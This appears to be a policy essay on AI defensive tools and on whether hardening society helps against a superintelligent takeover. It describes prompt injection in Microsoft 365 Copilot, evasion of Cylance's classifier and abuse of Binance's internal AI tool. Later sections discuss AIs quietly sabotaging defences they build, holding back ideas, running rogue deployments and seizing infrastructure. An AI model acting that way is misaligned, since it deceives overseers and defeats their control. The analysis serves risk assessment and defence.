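1. In June, an engineer on the team that managed Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool found through a search engine. Binance detected the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were.
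2. In September, the attackers approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews for a post at an invented company, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malicious software.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and they then moved on to other currencies.

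Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported no sign that anyone had stolen the wallets' secret keys. The attackers didn't need the keys, because the approval service accepted their instructions. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, though North Korea denied it.

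People disagree about how much AI had to do with the theft. Landymore (2026) makes the strongest claim in its headline, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. The June infection did begin while an engineer was installing an AI coding tool, as 채 (2026) reports in *바이낸스 63억 달러 해킹*. But criminals have long hidden malicious software in popular downloads, and any other program that engineers wanted could have been used the same way.

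Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, instead blamed the attackers' AI and complained that AI was making hacking much easier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research and deceive their targets, but this does not show that they needed AI to hack Binance.

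Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the abuse of Binance's own AI tool the only new element of the hack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. The other steps relied on familiar methods and on weaknesses such as reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and none of them required an AI model.

Segal's account fits the published facts best, but it leaves open whether the attackers could have reached the two developers' systems without the AI tool. They already controlled an engineer's computer and had nine more days before the theft, so they might have found another way. Binance's account is also preliminary and still subject to independent review (Makhana Mornings, *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus*, 2026).

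A later admission suggests that AI may have played a less obvious role in the theft. *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Yi He, Binance's co-chief executive, said in November that the company had loosened some employees' permissions that year while pushing to adopt AI. AI tools are more useful when they can reach more systems, so managers have a reason to relax rules that slow the tools down. The article does not directly link the looser permissions to the theft.

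The AI tool at Binance was internal, and published accounts don't describe it as defensive. The case is still relevant because a defensive tool that can act across a network often has broader permissions than an engineer's assistant.

Some of the cheapest precautions don't involve AI. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. Companies should also promise not to punish employees who report an infection picked up while job hunting. Binance is tightening access and has invited three outside firms to audit its security. It is also spending more on AI-enabled detection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. That spending makes the tighter access rules more important.

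### Instructions hidden in the data

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Someone who writes an email or web page can therefore include text that the model treats as an instruction. Defensive tools are especially exposed because much of their work is reading what attackers have written.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot could later leak private information while answering the employee's unrelated question. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

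Nobody knows how to remove this weakness completely. Rescorla advises companies to assume that a model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. For example, a company can restrict the model that reads suspicious emails to two outputs, "safe" or "suspicious", and have ordinary software act on the result. An attacker might still get a dangerous email labeled "safe", but could not make the model send files or reset a password. This is less convenient for the company because the model can no longer investigate an email and fix the problem by itself.

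### Many defenders, one model

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI tools that each miss 5% of attack methods, and a criminal tries one new method against all of them. On average, 50 hospitals suffer a break-in. If the tools are unrelated, the number will usually fall between 35 and 65. If all the hospitals use the same model, there is a 95% chance that none suffers a break-in and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do.

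The average is the same, but the second arrangement is much more dangerous because no hospital would be left to help the others. The criminal can also buy the product and test new methods privately until one works, so the chance of a simultaneous attack may be far higher than 5%.

In 2019, security researchers at Skylight Cyber found that adding harmless material to malicious files made the AI antivirus product Cylance classify close to 90% of a sample of 384 as safe. The same method worked on different kinds of malicious software, so a criminal who discovered it could have used it against any customer who relied on Cylance's model. Cylance's maker then changed the product.

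An AI model that reviews code can consistently miss certain kinds of flaws. The Canadian company Coinkite used AI to review the software in Coldcard, a small device that stores the keys to its owner's bitcoin. The AI missed a critical flaw in how separate parts of the software worked together, and thieves stole more than $100 million, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026). Other models might have caught the flaw, but if every wallet maker relied on the same one, similar flaws could survive in all their products.

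A company could use two defensive tools, but it needs to know whether they miss the same attacks. If each tool independently misses 5% of attacks, only 0.25% get past both. If both tools are built on the same underlying model, the figure could be close to 5%. Withers asks whether stronger AI systems find everything that weaker ones do. If they don't, an older or cheaper model could be a useful second check.

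### Depending on the supplier

When a supplier's defensive tool fails, customers can lose their own service as well as their protection. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, uses a machine-learning model to distinguish human visitors from automated ones. On 18 November 2025, a database change doubled the size of a file that the model needed. Cloudflare's software couldn't load the larger file and crashed, and sites including ChatGPT and X became unavailable to many users. As with CrowdStrike's faulty file, no attack was involved. Cloudflare took about three hours to restore most traffic.

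Governments can also ban a tool that customers depend on. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, and updates had to stop by 29 September. Kaspersky replaced its software on many customers' computers with another product, UltraAV, which surprised some customers. The US government imposed the ban for security reasons, but it still left customers about three months to replace software they had trusted with deep access to their computers.

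AI suppliers change their policies too. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by companies from China or other places it does not support, even if the customer operated elsewhere. Tighter safeguards could also affect defenders, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the person plans to fix or exploit it.

Most of the best models run on the supplier's computers, so a power company that followed the official advice to isolate its vital systems during an attack would lose any defence that depended on an outside model. It could run a smaller model on its own machines, but that model would probably be less capable. Rescorla writes that local models are somewhat safer but can still behave maliciously if an untrustworthy developer trained them.

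### What happens to human skill

Staff who rely on an AI tool may get worse at working without it, so they may be less able to take over when it fails than their organisation expects.

Some of the best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

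The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier or more tired. Doctors who used AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. This suggests that a heavier workload or a different mix of patients explains part of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts.

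The study gives reason to worry that security analysts would lose skill, but it doesn't show how much. Withers writes that people can trust automated results too much, and can lose track of what a system is doing because they rarely have to intervene. An analyst who takes over after a year of approving the tool's recommendations may need hours to understand the state of the network.

In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers computers that control physical equipment. It warns that staff who rely heavily on AI could lose the manual skills they would need in an outage. It advises operators to keep people responsible for decisions and to make sure that AI can fail without disrupting critical operations. It also advises against letting large language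 models make safety decisions.

### The substitution trap

Managers often buy an AI tool to supplement their analysts. If it performs well for a year, the analysts seem unnecessary, and the managers cut their jobs. The organization then depends on the tool alone, although nobody compared that arrangement with the original one.

Suppose a company faces ten serious intrusion attempts a year, and each successful one costs it $500,000. Its analysts cost $1 million a year and stop 80% of attempts. An AI tool costs $500,000 a year and stops 90%. If their misses are independent, together they stop 98%. The table shows the company's total cost, including losses, in an ordinary year and in a year when attackers have found a way past the tool.

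| Arrangement | Ordinary year | Year when the tool fails |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts only | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Analysts and tool | $1.6 million | $2.5 million |
| Tool only | $1.0 million | $5.5 million |

In an ordinary year, dismissing the analysts saves $600,000, and the company still suffers fewer intrusions than it did before it bought the tool. A manager who looks only at ordinary years will think the decision was a success. On average, keeping the analysts is cheaper if the chance of the tool failing in a given year is above one in six. If the chance is lower, dismissing them might be a reasonable bet, but it is not low-regret, because the company could end up $3.5 million worse off than if it had never bought the tool.

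Dismissing the analysts also weakens the company's position when the supplier raises its price. While the company has analysts, the tool prevents $900,000 of losses a year, so the company can refuse to pay more than that. Without them, the tool prevents $4.5 million a year, and the company might have to pay up to that much until it could hire and train a new team.

This problem arises only where an organization already has defenses that an AI tool could replace. A small firm with no security staff gains from a tool that stops 90% of attempted attacks, even if the tool is its only protection. Withers cites a 2024 CISA pilot which found that AI was best used to supplement existing tools for detecting flaws. Models have improved greatly since then, which makes it more tempting to replace those tools but doesn't remove the shared weaknesses.

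### Conditions for buying an AI defence

The company in the example could keep its possible losses small by meeting four conditions.

| Condition | What the company does | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Limited rights | Lets the tool isolate a laptop for an hour, but requires a person to approve changes to servers, backups and administrators' accounts | Slower responses to some attacks |
| A second method | Creates decoy accounts that no employee uses, so that any login raises an alarm | $50,000 |
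| Practice without the tool | Has analysts work without it on four days a year | About $10,000 in extra expected losses |
| An exit plan | Keeps its records in a format that other products can read, and tests a rival product | $40,000 |

Limiting the tool's rights could be the most expensive condition. Keeping one person available at all hours takes about five employees, who would cost $500,000 a year at $100,000 each. That is more than the $400,000 the tool saves in an ordinary year. The company could instead put its existing analysts on call and accept a delay at night. Automatic steps that are easy to reverse, such as isolating a laptop, would give them time to respond.

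The other three conditions together cost about $100,000 a year. After paying for them, the company gains $300,000 in an ordinary year from using the tool alongside its analysts. If intrusion attempts rise fivefold, it gains $3.9 million. If attackers find a way past the tool, it loses the $600,000 it spent on the tool and the three conditions, however many attempts there are. These figures assume that the analysts stay in practice. If their success rate fell by a fifth, roughly the relative fall in the colonoscopy study, the company could lose $4.6 million in a year when attempts rose fivefold and the tool failed.

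An AI defensive tool is low-regret for an organisation that meets these conditions and keeps its analysts. The safest use is finding flaws in code, because the tool needs no control over the live network and the fixes remain if the supplier disappears. A tool that replaces the analysts, or that can change any system without approval, is not low-regret, even if it stops more attacks in most years.

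## Whether hardening keeps its value against a superintelligent takeover

The defences described so far protect people against criminals, spies, accidents and disease. It is much less clear whether they would help against a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some researchers think a superintelligence trying to take over would get round anything people had built, while others think a hardened world could defeat or deter some attempts.

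### The takeover threshold

Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* defines the "takeover threshold" as the point at which an AI system is capable enough to disempower humanity. Hardening helps if it raises that threshold above what AI systems can do at the time. Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors, wants to raise it through measures including ways to disconnect a dangerous system quickly, training to help officials resist bribery and blackmail, keeping advanced AI away from nuclear weapons, and general disaster preparedness.

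Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI system attempts a takeover. (The probabilities in this section are illustrative.) An attacker below the old threshold would have failed anyway, and one above the new threshold will succeed anyway, so hardening changes the result only if the attacker's ability falls between the two. If there is a 5% chance of that when an attempt happens, hardening reduces the risk of a takeover by

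20% × 5% = 1 percentage point.

If a takeover killed everyone, a one-point gain would correspond to about 80 million lives on average. But this result depends on the 5% figure, which nobody has measured. Someone who expects AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks would put the figure close to zero, because AI would spend little time between the two thresholds. Someone who expects slower progress might put it at 30%, which would make the gain six points.

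The threshold can also fall. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) predicts that people will give AI systems wider permissions in more important jobs as the economic and strategic rewards grow. An AI that already runs power grids and factories needs less skill to seize them. A country could therefore install many defences and still have a lower threshold than before.

Hardening could also make people careless. Suppose the chance of a takeover attempt is 20%, and hardening lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds from 50% to 45%. The total risk then falls from 10% to 9%. If governments felt safe enough as a result to allow riskier AI, and the chance of an attempt rose to just over 22%, the total risk would be back at 10%.

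### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater, writing for RAND, hypothesize that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible. They build on earlier RAND work by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon on limits that would bind any intelligence. Some calculations take too long for any computer, information missing from a message cannot be extracted from it, and moving physical objects takes time and energy.

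The clearest example is the one-time pad, an old method of encryption. Alice and Bob meet and agree on a secret key of ten random letters. Alice later uses it to scramble a ten-letter message, shifting each letter by the matching letter of the key. For every possible ten-letter message, exactly one key would have produced the letters she sent, and all keys are equally likely, so someone who intercepts those letters can't tell which message she meant, however clever they are. The method is secure as long as the key is truly random, stays secret and is never reused.

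Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine an increasingly capable AI trying to read Alice's messages, until it can discover new physics. At each stage the defenders add a layer, such as keeping keys offline, shielding equipment from radio signals or adopting post-quantum encryption, with the one-time pad as the last resort. Mathematicians have proved that a one-time pad is secure, but they have not proved that the lattice problems behind ML-KEM, a post-quantum scheme, are hard.

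An AI might persuade Alice or Bob to reveal the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and that a failed attempt may expose the attacker. They suggest requiring several people to act together. If an AI had a 50% chance of persuading each of five people, it would persuade all five only 3% of the time. At 90% each, it would succeed 59% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because an argument that convinces one person may well convince the others.

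They claim that each layer makes an attacker use more time and computing power and makes detection more likely, which gives people a chance to respond, though the system remains vulnerable.

One objection is that human attackers have already beaten some of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control computers were not connected to the internet. The attack reportedly took a well-funded team years, so the isolation did make it harder, but a superintelligence might overcome the same obstacle easily.

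Scale is a more serious problem. Protecting messages between two careful people is far easier than protecting every weapons store, water supply and power station in the world, and checking all of them would take years. A superintelligence might also use science that nobody has thought to defend against. The physical limits would still apply to it, but people may be wrong about which systems depend on those limits for their security.

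### Surviving a shutdown

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. A response plan is useless in the impossible cases, so people have to prevent them by preparing in advance. Gruetzemacher suggests that large power stations keep a manual shutdown control that no software can override. Restarting the station would require two people. Robots' hardware would stop them from working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their authorisation.

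These measures are meant to turn an impossible recovery into a very expensive one. Gruetzemacher calls such resilience politically tractable. That is plausible for a power station but less so for robots, since manufacturers in every major country would have to adopt the same rule. The paper concedes that many such measures may achieve little unless countries adopt them worldwide, and it is unclear who could manage the work.

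Another kind of resilience limits the damage from the emergency response. An AI operating at global scale needs data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity, and people could try to stop it by shutting these down. In the most extreme case, they would cut power and halt production across whole countries, which could leave billions of people without food, water and medical care. Leaders who knew this might therefore wait too long to act.

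A shutdown is worth ordering if the chance that a takeover is under way exceeds

harm from the shutdown ÷ (harm from a takeover × chance that the shutdown prevents it).

If preparation cuts the harm from a shutdown by 80%, this break-even chance also falls by 80%. Leaders who would otherwise wait until they were 10% sure could act at 2%. They would order more unnecessary shutdowns, but each would do a fifth of the damage. Earlier action could also be more effective, because the AI would have had less time to spread.

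Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, although no government has acted on their findings. Medicines and electricity come next, and cold countries need a plan for losing gas supplies in winter. Manual fallbacks would have the same benefit, though their cost is rising. Switching off the computers is less dangerous if a water company can supply a town by hand.

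The shutdown may not work, however. In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread around the world. Disconnecting the internet could slow the AI down, but the network has too many alternative routes and operators for this to be fully effective. Vermeer also considers using specialised AI to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. This is speculative, and the specialised AI might also get out of control.

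Even if a shutdown stops the AI, people can't safely switch everything back on until they have removed every copy, because any that survive could start running again. Ireland's health service alone needed 130 days to restore its computers, so a few days' supply of food and medicine would not be enough.

Officials don't appear ready for such a decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues) describes a RAND exercise in which many participants said current capabilities could not cope with the simulated cyberattack. If a rogue AI was behind it, they thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far. They wanted a detailed response plan and stronger infrastructure before a crisis. The exercise is evidence of how prepared participants felt, and the outcome of a real attack would depend on how closely the AI resembled the one in the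 scenario.

Accidents are easier to prepare for than a deliberate takeover. If several AI systems interact so fast that people lose control without any of the systems intending it, an automatic circuit breaker could disconnect them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Gruetzemacher thinks companies and governments could install such breakers now with little political downside. If a breaker fails, it should disconnect the systems.

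### Stopping a biological attack

In one ending of *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 by releasing biological weapons that spread unnoticed and then become lethal. Buterin objected that in this story the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly change, even though medicine cures ageing by 2029.

Buterin estimated that a combination of defences could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. Cleaner air might cut it by a factor of 4, rapid tests so that infected people can isolate immediately by a factor of 3, and boosting the immune system in the nose and lungs by a factor of 1.5. Together, these multiply to 18.

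A disease stops spreading when each infected person passes it to fewer than one other person on average. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, spreads from each infected person to about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut would bring that number down to between 0.7 and 1, so Buterin is right that the full set of defences could stop even measles. A tenfold cut would leave the number between 1.2 and 1.8, so the disease would keep spreading, though more slowly.

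Coverage matters even more. If the defences reached only the places where half of infections occur, a disease that normally spread to 15 people would still spread to about eight. Adding more filters to buildings that already have them would hardly lower that number. The calculation also assumes that an attacker would use something that behaves like an ordinary airborne disease. Buterin acknowledges that these defences do not cover very small armed drones or mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules).

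Buterin names three conditions for the defences to work. Local authorities outside the hostile AI's control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to disable all their defences at once by hacking. And it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin expects defenders to beat hackers in the end because developers will use AI to remove flaws before they release their software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, calls the balance between AI-enabled attack and defence uncertain. To protect people from AI persuasion, Buterin wants them to have their own AI to check what they read. A slightly weaker AI might be enough to expose a stronger one's tricks, but only if it serves the user's interests.

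### Would an AI be deterred?

Buterin argues that an AI already in a powerful position would have a lot to lose, so a high chance of its takeover attempt even partly failing could deter it, though he doesn't expect a clean victory for humans. Gruetzemacher makes a similar argument about shutdowns, which would deter an AI only if it believed leaders would order one.

In the earlier example, hardening reduced the success rate of attempts from 50% to 45%, which cut the total risk from 10% to 9%. If it also reduced the chance of an attempt from 20% to 16%, the risk would fall to 7.2%. Deterrence would then account for more than half of the benefit.

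An AI might respond to strong defences by waiting until it was more capable. The delay would give people more time to discover that it was misaligned, but if they didn't, its eventual takeover attempt would be more likely to succeed. Gruetzemacher points out that a system that expects to be replaced soon may take large risks, because it has little to gain from waiting. AI companies replace their models often, so this could be common.

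### Defences built by the attacker

The sharpest criticism of Buterin's argument is that people would rely on AI to build most of these defences. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post about Buterin's essay, Abram Demski pointed out that the best AIs in the scenario are all allied, so they could fail to build any defence that stood in the way of a takeover, or build it badly. Demski also thought a superintelligence would probably find a better attack than any people had planned for.

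Kokotajlo thought this kind of sabotage would be easy to hide. The AIs could visibly fund many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. He compared this with OpenAI's handling of the risk that AI will concentrate power. The company could do more to reform its governance, but outsiders can't agree on whether its choices are reasonable or sinister, so little happens.

Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, replied that an AI engaging in sabotage would risk being caught. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a good idea that the AI should have found, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and could train it not to. But Davidson doubted that a company would make this much effort.

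Lukas Finnveden thought the pressure on the AIs would be substantial if the whole company demanded good defences. Kokotajlo accepted this but had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted their AI and only a few junior employees were worried. The disagreement is therefore partly about how suspicious people would be. Davidson's test also works only while human experts can still recognise a good idea, which becomes less likely as AI surpasses them.

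Defenders would probably want to use models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and there is already some reason to be suspicious of these companies' models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the most capable internal models at all four. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without humans knowing. This is far short of a takeover.

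Defences that work without AI, such as air filters, paper maps and manual valves, don't rely on an AI that could decide to let an attacker through, although an AI could still interfere with the factories that make them. People could also build these defences now, while AI is less capable and easier to check.

### One leading AI or several

Buterin concedes that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead, so his argument depends on others keeping up. Kokotajlo agreed that a rival, friendly superintelligence could foil any particular plan of attack, including a biological one. But he feared that a six-month lead would be too large, because the stronger AI could find a strategy that the weaker one had missed, or undermine the weaker one's defences. He would be more optimistic if several companies were within three months of the leader.

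Davidson thought a six-month lag seemed fine because a takeover would require physical equipment that takes years to build. That could be right for an AI that needed robot factories, since its rivals would have years to respond, but an AI that relied on hacking and persuasion might need only days.

At least one leading company would also need an AI that is on people's side. Kokotajlo expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months, so the careful company might fall out of the leading group. Finnveden thought that if all the leading AIs were misaligned, they would probably cooperate against humans and divide the gains. Another commenter suggested that one might instead side with humanity in exchange for a larger share, but Thane Ruthenis replied that people would have no way to enforce the deal.

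Demski noted that even hundreds of companies may not provide much protection if they train their models on similar data by similar methods. A group of 1,000 hospitals that all rely on one security model has the same weakness.

### How fast AI is improving

If AI takes years to pass from the old threshold to the new one, people have time to notice dangerous behaviour and respond. Suppose hardening raises the threshold by as much as AI used to improve in a year. If AI now improves twice as fast, the same hardening gives people only six months.

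METR found roughly this at Anthropic. After investigating for about 11 weeks, it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range of the estimate as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

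Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers must be working for the overall pace of AI progress to double. Part of that progress comes from more computing power, so better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as researchers' work, so the researchers must be working perhaps four to nine times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimated 12 times. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

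Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he previously thought. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it. But even without an intelligence explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, a pace he says people can't handle.

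However, progress is uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. A takeover would be an open-ended task that an AI could not practise in full, so poor judgement might hold it back for longer than its coding skills suggest, though perhaps still not for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, so it is harder to tell how close AI is to the threshold.

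The evidence from 2026 weakens the case for any hardening that takes many years. It doesn't settle whether AI will cross the threshold suddenly, because even at double the pace, several years could pass between human-level AI and AI that no defence could stop.

### Time to install the defences

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, doubts that people will build defences in time. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He added that governments didn't shut down risky virus research even after Covid, let alone invest heavily in defences.

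The cuts to American genomic surveillance support this view. The move to post-quantum cryptography is a partial counterexample, since it began before anyone could break the older methods. But it may take until 2035, which would be far too slow if superintelligence arrived in 2028.

Buterin replies that AI would also speed up the defenders. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and filters in buildings. This works only if the second-strongest AI is trustworthy and its owners give it the job before an attack begins.

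How long a defence takes to put in place should affect its priority. A city can store food or buy air filters within months, while replacing the controls of a national power grid could take a decade. If there is a 40% chance that a takeover attempt comes before the new controls are ready, their expected value against such an attempt falls by about 40%.

### What the measures are worth here

The measures are valuable if they make a takeover attempt fail, or if they help people survive a failed attempt and the shutdown that stops it, but they have no value once a takeover has succeeded.

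| Measure | What it could still do | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Manual fallbacks, cash and food reserves | Keep people alive during a shutdown | The shutdown outlasts the supplies |
| Offline backups | Help rebuild clean systems after a failed attempt | The AI had already tampered with the copies |
| Air filters and biosurveillance | Slow or reveal an engineered disease | The attack takes another form, or nobody acts on the warning |
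| Patching, strong login and call-backs | Stop weaker AI systems and slow stronger ones | The AI finds unknown flaws or persuades the people in charge |
| DNA order screening | Make dangerous materials harder to get | The AI controls a supplier or has its own equipment |
| AI defensive tools | Respond as fast as the attacker | The tool is itself misaligned or shares the attacker's weaknesses |
| Universal surveillance | Catch some human accomplices | The AI seizes the system |

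Manual fallbacks and reserves keep the most value because they don't depend on anyone outwitting the AI. They help only if most of a country can live without the systems that the AI needs, since a few towns with hand-operated water pumps would not change a president's decision about whether to shut those systems down.

Patching and strong logins are useful mainly against AI that is dangerous but not yet superintelligent, such as a small rogue deployment looking for computers to run on. Stopping such a deployment early could prevent a larger attempt. These measures might delay a superintelligence by only hours or days, which matters only if somebody is ready to use the time.

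AI defensive tools and universal surveillance could make a takeover easier, because a hostile AI could exploit the tools' access rights and use the surveillance to find the people organising resistance.

A single company should leave this benefit out of its budget, because its backups can't noticeably raise the takeover threshold. They have to justify their cost by protecting against ransomware and ordinary failures. A government can count the benefit because it can prepare a whole country. If its planners accept the one percentage point from the first example, they should also state the 5% estimate it rests on, so that someone who thinks the figure is 0.1% can see that the gain would shrink to 0.02 percentage points.
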